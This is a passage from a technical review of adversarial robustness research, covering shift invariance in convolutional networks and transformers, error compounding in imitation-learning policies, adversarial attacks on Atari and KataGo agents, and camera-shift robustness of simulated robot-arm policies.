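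| Dataset | Less consistent networks | More consistent networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Three-layer dense network, 29.2%; AlexNet, 34.8% | ResNets, above 75% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, 78.1% | Other convolutional networks, above 85% |
| ImageNet, after training on ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/32, 78.1%; ViT-B/16, 83.5% | ResNet-50, 87.2%; ResNet-101, 88.3% |

Several other differences could explain these results. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the more robust networks were also less accurate on unaltered images. If accurate networks rely on useful but fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, then a network that fails to learn them will be less accurate and have fewer weaknesses to exploit. Depth is another confound, since AlexNet has eight main layers and ImageNet ResNets have at least 18. Singla and colleagues did check whether batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training,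 could explain the difference, but AlexNet was more robust even than VGG networks without it. The transformers and ResNets in the last row had the same training data but differ in almost every part of their design.

The attacks were also fairly weak, with ten gradient steps from one random starting point, so networks with less informative gradients could have looked more robust than they were.

### When invariance increases the margin

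Singla and colleagues also built artificial datasets to find out when shift invariance reduces robustness. In one, each class contained *n* random vectors of 2,000 numbers, all at right angles to each other. The shifted copies of just one of these vectors span all 2,000 dimensions. In another, the vectors were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so the shifted copies add no new dimensions.

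The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbation needed to change a label.

| Data and network | *n* = 50 | *n* = 100 | *n* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, dense | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, dense | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

For the waves, the result reversed, and the convolutional network withstood perturbations two to three times as large as the dense one did. The effect of invariance therefore depends on the data.

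To separate the effect of the number of dimensions from that of the distance between classes, Singla and colleagues added a shared component to all the random vectors in each class, which keeps the classes apart. They tested only dense networks this way. Without the shared component, the perturbation needed fell from 0.106 to 0.060 as *n* rose from 50 to 200. With a component of size 0.3, it stayed between 0.170 and 0.181. The distance between classes therefore seems to predict robustness better than the number of dimensions. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that invariance adds dimensions, which reduces robustness by bringing the classes closer together.

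### Small filters and fine detail

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, give a different reason why convolution might matter. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading, and high frequencies carry fine texture.

A filter that covers only a few pixels can't select a narrow band of frequencies. For example, in a row of eight pixels, a filter with eight equal weights responds to uniform brightness and gives 0 for every wave that repeats a whole number of times across the row, but a filter with a single weight responds equally to all of those waves, including the one with the highest frequency. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that networks with small filters therefore tend to learn high-frequency features, and that the perturbations that fool them are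 also high-frequency.

To test this, they hid a faint pattern for each class in the CIFAR-10 training and test images. Each pattern contained only low, medium or high frequencies. They measured how accurately different networks classified the images. The table shows results for linear networks with three hidden layers. Without a hidden pattern, the same kinds of network reached about 35% to 41% accuracy.

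| Network | Low-frequency pattern | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small filters | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Convolutional, filters as wide as the image | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small filters with separate weights at each position | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Dense | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Only the network with small, shared filters made much use of the medium and high frequencies. The network with small filters but separate weights at each position did far worse, so small filters alone weren't enough.

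Vision transformers have almost no convolution, and the perturbations that fooled them contained more low-frequency energy than those that fooled a ResNet-18. The attack still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every architecture in the study, so the frequency bias affects which perturbations work without preventing the attack.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found the same difference by removing high frequencies from adversarial images. With only the lowest frequencies left, convolutional networks classified adversarial and ordinary images about equally well. As the researchers restored higher frequencies, the networks' accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40% and then fell to 0%. Transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on adversarial images than on ordinary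 ones even with only low frequencies, and their accuracy on the complete adversarial images was also 0%.

Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out the harmful frequencies as a defence. But they attacked networks without such a filter, and an attacker who knew about the filter could put the whole perturbation into the frequencies it lets through.

The frequency bias can't explain why shift-invariant networks were less robust on MNIST. Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference in frequency between networks trained on MNIST, whose digits contain little useful fine detail. In the two-dot problem, the harmful perturbation is a uniform darkening, which has the lowest possible frequency. Small margins and high-frequency features are therefore separate weaknesses.

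### Training for movement and training for pixel changes

Learning invariance from shifted and rotated images may also make networks less robust to adversarial perturbations. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with progressively larger random rotations or shifts. The network's labels became more stable under these changes but less stable under projected gradient descent attacks. Adversarial training with larger perturbation limits had the opposite effect. The researchers report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and for networks designed to handle rotation.

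Engstrom and colleagues' results fit this pattern on digits but not on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training slightly improved accuracy under the worst shift and rotation. Kamath and colleagues measured random shifts and rotations instead of the worst ones, so the results don't strictly conflict.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off between accuracy under attack and accuracy on shifted inputs for artificial data. Each input has one reliable value, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability *p*, and *d* weak values, which are mostly noise but together predict the label well. Shifts rearrange the weak values and leave the reliable one in place. The average of each weak value differs between the two classes by only 4/√*d*, so an attacker can make all of them indicate the wrong class with tiny changes. If a classifier's accuracy under attack is at least 1 − η, its accuracy on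 shifted inputs is at most η*p*/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unperturbed inputs can be at most 19% accurate on shifted inputs. A classifier that uses only the reliable value is 95% accurate on both. The theorem therefore allows good performance on both kinds of input, but rules out exceeding 95% on both.

When Kamath and colleagues trained a network for one kind of robustness and then for the other, it lost much of the first. They got a better balance by perturbing images they had already shifted or rotated, and gradually increasing the size of both changes. At least part of the trade-off therefore comes from the training method.

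### Padding and filter size

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, varied the padding and filter width of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over ten training runs. The attacks on ordinary networks had a much smaller perturbation limit because these networks all scored close to zero or below chance at the usual limit, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

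| Filter width | Ordinary training, zero padding | Ordinary training, circular padding | Adversarial training, zero padding | Adversarial training, circular padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 10.4% | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| 7 | 29.1% | 17.9% | 37.4% | 30.2% |
| 9 | 39.2% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 31.1% |

Circular padding makes a layer with a stride of 1 exactly shift-equivariant, so Singla and colleagues would predict its poor results. But this ResNet also has layers that skip positions, and Gavrikov and Keuper didn't measure its shift consistency. Circular padding also creates an artificial seam where opposite edges of the image meet. With adversarial training and the narrowest filters, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 71.8% to 69.2%. The results therefore only weakly support a link between invariance and vulnerability.

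Padding also affects robustness, and its effect depends on the attack. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many L-infinity perturbations of networks without adversarial training were unusually strong or weak near the image border, where filters overlap the padding. In adversarially trained networks, zero padding did best under AutoAttack but was never the best when they averaged over several separate attacks.

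Wider filters made ordinary networks much more robust to the weak attacks, as the frequency argument suggests, though wider filters also add weights. After adversarial training, filter width made almost no difference. The effect of an architectural choice in ordinary networks can therefore disappear when training includes perturbations.

### Convolutional networks and transformers after adversarial training

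Early comparisons seemed to favour transformers. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that these comparisons often set large transformers with extensive pretraining against smaller convolutional networks. In fairer comparisons, the advantage mostly disappeared against the kind of attack used in training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites Bai and colleagues' finding that transformers are not inherently more robust when both architectures use the same training settings.

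*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists results for a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S of similar size, both trained by Bai and colleagues. Under L-infinity attacks at 4/255, the ResNet scored 35.5% and the transformer 36.6%. Under L2 attacks, which were not used to train either network, the ResNet scored 18.2% and the transformer 41.4%, so the transformer's robustness transferred much better to a new kind of perturbation.

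Singh and colleagues then compared transformers with ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional design. They also changed the *stem*, the part of a network that first processes the image. In the transformers, they used four convolutional layers, each with a stride of 2, instead of cutting the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches. These layers produce a grid of the same size but let information cross the patch boundaries. In ConvNeXt, which normally starts with 4-by-4-pixel patches, they used two convolutional layers instead.

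The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained only against L-infinity perturbations. The L1 limit caps the sum of all the changes.

| Network | Millions of weights | Unaltered images | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, limit 2 | L1, limit 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22.1 | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 22.8 | 72.6% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
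| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 28.6 | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 87.1 | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 88.8 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |

The convolutional stem raised the small transformer's accuracy by four points against L-infinity perturbations and by more than eleven points against both L2 and L1 perturbations. When both designs used this stem, ConvNeXt was one to two points more accurate against the kind of perturbation used in training, while the transformer was more accurate against the other two kinds. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither design is a clear winner.

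Training methods had a larger effect than the choice between these designs. With a basic method (random starting weights, random crops and 50 passes through the data), the plain ViT-S scored 31.8% under L-infinity attacks. The score rose to 44.0% when training started from an ordinarily trained network, used heavy augmentation and ran for 300 passes. This 12-point gain is more than twice the gap between the plain ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T.

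Newer comparisons are mixed too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranked networks after brief adversarial training on new tasks. ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50, each trained with two different losses, took the top four places. Plain transformers ranked lower, for example 18th and 22nd, but so did one version of the larger ConvNeXt-B, at 24th. The toolkit paper *EasyRobust* (2025) instead reports that adversarially trained transformers have an advantage over convolutional networks.

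Published robust models are hard to compare because they often differ in training as well as design. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four models, all trained against the same perturbation limit of 4/255. The ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and a different optimisation method, while the ConvNeXt and the two transformers trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation. A lower score for the ResNet could therefore come from its design or its training.

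### How both findings can hold

Most of the evidence that convolution hurts robustness comes from ordinary training, while most of the evidence that it helps comes from adversarial training. The two-dot problem shows why the training method could matter. Ordinary training only requires the network to label the two unaltered images correctly, and the mean-brightness rule does that. If training also includes perturbations of size 0.1, the brightness rule fails on them for any image larger than 10 by 10 pixels, while the network with biases still labels them correctly. Adversarial training therefore penalises the fragile solution, and a convolutional network can represent a better one.

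The two groups of studies also test different properties. Singla and colleagues' theorem concerns exact shift invariance, but ConvNeXt isn't exactly invariant because it skips positions, and a convolutional stem doesn't make a transformer invariant either. The benefits Singh and colleagues found could come from combining neighbouring pixels across patch boundaries, or from easier training, since earlier work had found that convolutional stems make ordinary training more stable. Singh and colleagues did not determine why the stem helps so much against L1 and L2 attacks.

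A more direct test would adversarially train two versions of the same network, one ordinary and one exactly shift-invariant. Adaptive polyphase sampling would be a good way to make the second version invariant because it adds no trainable weights. If the invariant version were less robust under the same attacks, the loss of robustness that Singla and colleagues describe would persist after adversarial training. None of these studies includes that comparison, though Gavrikov and Keuper's experiment with circular padding comes closest.

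## When perception errors become failures of a policy

In a closed loop, later actions can correct a mistake or add to it. The harm from a small perception error therefore depends on this loop as well as the network.

### Planning or feedback

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) argue for planning, using Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A reactive policy learns which actions earn points in which situations, so its actions can be wrong in a new layout even though the ball and paddle still follow the same rules. A system that has learned the rules can plan new actions for that layout. The argument extends to brittle perception, because a reactive policy acts directly on whatever its network computes, whereas a planner predicts the results of several actions and can reject a bad one.

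In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved that a policy that doesn't plan can perform almost as well as the expert it imitates, provided that its training data include the situations its own mistakes lead to and that it can recover from those mistakes. For example, a driver who drifts towards the kerb can recover without a plan by habitually steering away from kerbs. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), Kostrikov and colleagues report that randomly shifting the training images was enough to make a standard learning method competitive at controlling simulated bodies from pixels.

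These positions predict different results when a policy encounters a small, unfamiliar change. If feedback and varied data are enough, performance should drop and then recover. If planning is necessary, performance should collapse without it, and adding search should prevent the collapse.

### Why a policy has to know where things are

A Breakout policy has to move the paddle left when the ball is on the left and right when it is on the right, so it needs equivariance rather than the invariance a classifier needs.

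If one bright pixel in a row of seven marks the ball, global pooling gives 1 for both (0,1,0,0,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,0,0,1,0), so the policy can't tell which direction to choose. A dense unit with the weights (−3,−2,−1,0,1,2,3) gives −2 and 2, which could be used directly as the horizontal velocity of a paddle in the middle, with negative values moving it left.

But training sets each of those weights separately. If the ball appears only at positions 3 to 5 during training and later turns up at position 6, the convolutional layers still respond correctly. The dense unit, which turns the ball's position into an action, then multiplies that response by a weight that training never adjusted, so the paddle may go the wrong way.

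A designer can avoid part of this problem with fixed coordinates. If *r*(*x*) is the response at position *x*, then Σₓ *x* *r*(*x*) / Σₓ *r*(*x*) is the average position of the response. This average equals 6 for a ball at position 6, even if no ball appeared there during training. Later layers still have to learn what to do when the average is 6.

The correct action often depends on the distance between two objects, such as a ball and a paddle in a game. If the camera shifts and both move one pixel to the right in the image, the ball from 6 to 7 and the paddle from 4 to 5, the distance is still 2 and the action should stay the same. If only the ball moves, the action may have to change. A dense layer can learn to calculate this distance, but its structure doesn't guarantee the same result everywhere in the image.

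Deep Q-networks (DQN), a 2015 method that learned many Atari video games from pixels by trial and error, use a network of this kind. Three convolutional layers with strides of 4, 2 and 1 reduce frames of 84 by 84 pixels to 64 maps of 7 by 7. A dense layer of 512 units follows, with 3,136 × 512 = 1,605,632 weights, about 95% of the total. Almost all of the network's weights are therefore tied to particular positions. Because the strides multiply to 8, even the convolutional layers' output shifts exactly with the image only when the image moves by a multiple of 8 pixels.

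### How errors grow or shrink in a closed loop

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much mistakes can cost a policy that copies an expert. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each of *T* steps, measured on situations the expert visits. After one mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went, where its training gives no guidance, and every remaining step may go wrong. If each bad step costs 1, a mistake at the first step costs up to *T*, a mistake at the second up to *T* − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most about

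ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε × *T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of *T*. (Their theorem states the bound as *T*²ε.) If the policy recovered immediately from each mistake, the cost would be only *T*ε. For 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the two figures are about 5 and 0.1. For 200 steps, they are about 20 and 0.2.

The 2011 paper introduced a procedure called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to get closer to the smaller figure:

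1. Train the policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain, and return to step 2.

In a kart-racing game, the resulting policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training, while a policy trained only on the expert's own laps didn't improve with more of them.

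The DAgger bound is roughly *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Corrective data help only where recovery is possible. A kart that touches the edge of the track loses a moment, so *u* is small. If the kart could fall into a canyon and never get out, *u* would be about as large as *T*, and the bound would grow with *T*² again.

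A simple equation describes errors of position rather than mistaken choices. Let *e*(*t*) be the distance from the intended path at step *t*, and let

*e*(*t* + 1) = *a* *e*(*t*) + *d*.

Here *d* is the new error added at each step, for instance because the network misjudges where an object is, and *a* is the share of the old error that remains after the policy reacts. With *d* = 1 and *a* = 0.9, an error that starts at 0 grows to 1, 1.9 and 2.71, then levels off at *d*/(1 − *a*) = 10. With the same *d* and *a* = 1.05, the policy's reaction increases the old error by 5% at each step, and the error reaches about 2,610 after 100 steps.

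| New error at each step | Error after 100 steps, *a* = 0.9 | Error after 100 steps, *a* = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 10 | 2,610 |
| Always +0.5 | 5 | 1,305 |
| +1 or −1 at random (typical size) | 2.3 | 411 |

Halving the perception error halves the result in both columns, but the columns differ from each other by far more than a factor of two. The last row shows the closed-loop version of the difference between random noise and a searched perturbation. Random errors partly cancel, while an attacker or a slightly crooked camera causes errors in the same direction at every step.

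In a real policy, *a* depends on the size of the error. Small errors leave the view familiar, so the policy corrects them, but large ones lead to views that training didn't cover. Suppose *a* is 0.9 while the error is at most 8 and 1.05 above that. With *d* = 0.5, the error approaches 5. With *d* = 1, it passes 8 at step 16 and then grows without limit. This policy would look reliable in tests with small disturbances and fail when the disturbance was twice as large, so both positions could be right about it.

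### Perturbed frames in Atari games

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method to policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained each policy with DQN, TRPO or A3C. Each policy received the last four greyscale frames, at 84 by 84 pixels each, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. The attack treated the policy's preferred action as the correct label.

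Changing each value by at most 0.001 was often enough to cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the altered frame as such a file would erase the change. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the program, after the camera or game had delivered the image. The result shows how sensitive the networks are, but it is not a realistic attack on a camera.

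Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels. With 28,224 values and a limit of 0.001 per value, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. These attacks lowered scores the most. In one Pong example, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Perturbations computed for one policy also worked, though less well, on other policies, including those trained with a different method. Policies trained with DQN were the most vulnerable.

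When every frame is attacked, a policy has little chance to correct its errors, because each correction starts from another false image. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) is a harder test of the view that feedback corrects perception errors, because its attacker chose which frames to attack and left the rest unchanged. The attacker saw only the policy's inputs and action probabilities, and changed very few pixels. In Breakout, changing 0.01% of the input, about one pixel in an 84 by 84 frame, significantly lowered the scores of all the policies tested. Attacking 1% of the frames was enough to defeat the DQN policy completely.

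Breakout is an example of why so few frames can matter. The agent has time to correct a wrong move while the ball is rising, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses a life, and no later action can restore it. In the DAgger bound, this means *u* is small in most frames and large in a few. A random error would usually fall in a harmless frame, but an attacker can wait for a critical one.

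### Moved objects and simplified games

A trained policy can fail without an attacker. Kansky and colleagues trained A3C, which produces a reactive policy, on standard Breakout, then tested it without further training on altered versions of the game, including one with the paddle a few pixels higher. They compared it with their own Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect, looks ahead for a reachable reward, and works backwards to find the actions that lead to it.

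| Change to Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image plus object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on standard Breakout, so moving the paddle did not lower its score. Kansky and colleagues don't give A3C's score on the standard game, so we can't calculate how much its score fell. They trained A3C on only 200,000 frames and averaged the best two of five attempts. Its scores also varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 20 for the 0.6 score. Weak training may account for part of the gap.

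In the middle column, A3C received extra channels that marked the shape each pixel belonged to and the exact position of every part of the paddle. It still scored far below the Schema Network, so misperceiving the paddle can't be the main reason for the low score. The fault probably lies in how A3C turns position into action.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. The Schema Network received a ready-made list of objects instead of an image, so it couldn't make perception errors. It also applies each learned rule, such as "a ball that hits the paddle bounces up", at every position, much as a convolutional layer applies a filter. Some of its advantage may come from sharing rules across positions, which a reactive policy could also do.

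In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of the same kind. They changed values in the games' memory to produce versions with different colours, missing enemies or stationary obstacles, which should be no harder for a person. The policies had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, and each played 30 episodes of every version.

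In Space Invaders, the researchers moved the player's protective shields 1 or 3 pixels to the right, a change people often don't notice. The usual preprocessing shrinks the game's screen from 160 pixels wide to 84, so the policies received shifts of only about 0.5 and 1.6 pixels.

| Training method | Original game | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
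| M-DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

DQN lost about 70% of its score after a one-pixel shift and almost 90% after a three-pixel shift. Scores vary so much between episodes that, at one pixel, only DQN's drop exceeds the reported uncertainty, and only barely. At three pixels, the drops for the three DQN variants are clear, but those for PPO and IMPALA are not. IMPALA, which uses a more elaborate convolutional network, kept most of its score. The effect of a small shift therefore ranges from slight to severe among reactive policies that play the same game.

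Many of the other failures have little to do with perception. In Pong, the computer opponent moves up and down with the ball, and policies learn to use the opponent's paddle as a clue to where the ball is. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still while the ball flew towards the policy's side, DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. This resembles the learned-features account of adversarial errors, since the policy relied on a pattern that predicted success in training but not in the changed game. In Freeway, a road-crossing game, DQN's score dropped from 27 to 0 when all the cars stood still, although crossing had become trivial.

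Blüml and colleagues also tested policies that receive a description of the objects instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these policies, as expected, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores considerably, so better perception removes only some of the causes of failure.

For comparison, about 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. People had an advantage because they had more practice by the time they reached the changed version and could adapt while playing it, whereas the policies' weights stayed fixed. That advantage seems too small to explain why a policy scores 0 when the traffic stops. None of the tested policies plans ahead, so the study can't show whether planning would have helped.

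### Random shifts in control from pixels

The feedback position relies on varied training data, and random shifts are its best-known example in control from images. Kostrikov and colleagues used random crops to shift 84-by-84 images by up to 4 pixels in each direction. They shifted the images drawn from stored experience for training, but not the images the policy saw while collecting that experience. With these shifts, soft actor-critic (SAC) worked from pixels without the additional training objectives that others had used.

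*Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) casts doubt on the idea that the policies succeeded because they had learned to tolerate shifts. In these simulated tasks, the camera is fixed relative to the agent's body, so the view never shifts in the way the augmentation imitates. The paper tested DrQ-v2, a later method that also relies on random shifts, on a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run. Training made no consistent progress without shifts. However, a policy trained with shifts for only the first 500,000 steps ended up slightly better than one trained with shifts throughout.

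The paper concludes that the shifts mainly prevent instability early in training. They may also make the policy more tolerant of a moved camera, but high scores with a fixed camera are not evidence of this. Testing it requires moving the camera after training, as studies of robot arms do.

### Go as a test of search

In the board game Go, researchers can turn planning on and off in the same system. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, contains a network that proposes moves and estimates who is winning. Without search, KataGo plays the network's preferred move, which makes it a reactive policy. With search, it follows many possible continuations, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and explores the promising ones further. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

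KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, and an attacker can change that input only by making legal moves. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019) introduced this kind of attack in simulated robot contests, where opponents won by moving in ways that produced natural but unusual observations. The failures in Go therefore involve unusual positions rather than small perturbations. Adding one stone can also change who is actually winning, whereas shifting a photograph by one pixel never changes which animal it shows.

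Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first successful strategy got KataGo, playing without search, to end the game early, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it. The researchers then trained a second opponent against KataGo with this rule added. This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Amateurs can easily beat the second opponent, yet it won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search.

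Search weakened this "cyclic" attack without stopping it. The table also includes later versions of KataGo, which had been trained on cyclic positions, and two programs from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits are enough to make the 2022 version much stronger than the best human players.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by a cyclic attacker |
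|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | 100,000 | 18% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
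| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each retrained program faced an attacker adapted to it, and the attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The figures for 1 and 10 million visits come from 50 games each, and the figure for 100,000 visits comes from 40. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

Search helps less than one might expect because it depends on the same network. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before it loses the ring. Most positions the search examines come before the capture and contain the same misjudged ring, so combining thousands of estimates doesn't correct the shared error. Feedback also comes too late, because the program can no longer save the stones by the time its estimate falls.

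Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness with a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones because it overlooks a rule against repeating positions. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but its win rate fell faster than that of cyclic attacks as KataGo searched more. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer explained that the error becomes apparent within two or three moves, so a search that looks slightly further ahead finds it. Search can evidently correct a network's misjudgement when the consequences are close enough for it to reach.

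### Retraining and a different architecture

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a version using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against retrained networks, and it won almost half its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic strategy. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* describes the December 2023 version's defences as still incomplete.

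Tseng and colleagues tried a more systematic defence. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final program rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against when it used at least 16 visits. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when that program used 512 visits, though only 4% when it used 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds did much better against heavy search, winning 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

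Like DAgger, this procedure adds situations in which the policy has just failed to each round of training. But DAgger's guarantee covers the situations that the policy's own actions lead to in a fixed environment, and an opponent who looks for new situations changes the environment after training. KataGo's developer adds that cyclic positions come in a huge number of variants (with different ring sizes or different groups inside the ring, for example) and are too rare in ordinary training games for the network to learn them well. Human players recognise that the variants call for the same response, but the networks' practice on one variant carried over poorly to others.

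The developer had suggested that convolution might be responsible, because a network built from local filters could learn a rule for judging groups of stones that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer to play Go. It reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. An attacker adapted to it won 78% of games when the transformer used twice as many visits, and even the original attacker, trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% when it used 512. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

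Their transformer was weaker than KataGo's convolutional networks for the same amount of search. KataGo's public training run had switched to transformers by September 2026, so stronger ones now exist. Training new opponents to attack these models would test the architectural explanation again, without the transformer being the weaker player.

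## How robot policies behave when the camera or the object moves

Unlike KataGo, a robot arm has to work out where things are from camera images. Many current arms run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs motions. A *world-action model* (WAM) also learns to predict how the scene will change. These policies usually output a batch of motions and carry out several of them before taking in a new image.

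Researchers do most of this testing in simulators because moving a real camera by exact amounts for thousands of trials would be very slow. The results below come from simulation unless otherwise noted.

### High scores on the LIBERO tasks

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks in four groups of ten. In each task a robot arm handles household objects, for example by putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The usual score is the success rate over 50 attempts per task, and many policies score above 95%.

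*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) explains why such scores are weak evidence of how a policy performs under changed conditions. The test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by too little for a person to see. A policy could therefore score well by repeating a motion from training. For example, if a gripper can still grasp a bottle 2 cm from its usual place, and the test never moves the bottle more than 1 cm, replaying the right motion will succeed every time.

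Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for the empty spot, and when they typed "fdsgfdsgsd" as the instruction, it still fetched the salad dressing. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often each failure happens.

The policies do use their cameras, however. When *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. But a black frame is unlike anything in training, so this doesn't show how precisely the policies use a normal image.

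A test in *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) better shows how much feedback the tasks require. LingBot-VA, a WAM that predicts future images, received one real image at the start of each task and then only its own predictions. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%. It did worst on the long tasks, at 22%, but still completed 81% of the tasks in the "goal" group. A policy can therefore finish more than half of the LIBERO tasks without real images of the results of its actions.

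### How far the camera moved

Fei and colleagues tested ten VLAs on altered versions of the tasks, changing one thing at a time. They changed the external camera, which watches the scene from a fixed point, in three ways:

- They moved it back, to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance.
- They moved it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees.
- They turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees.

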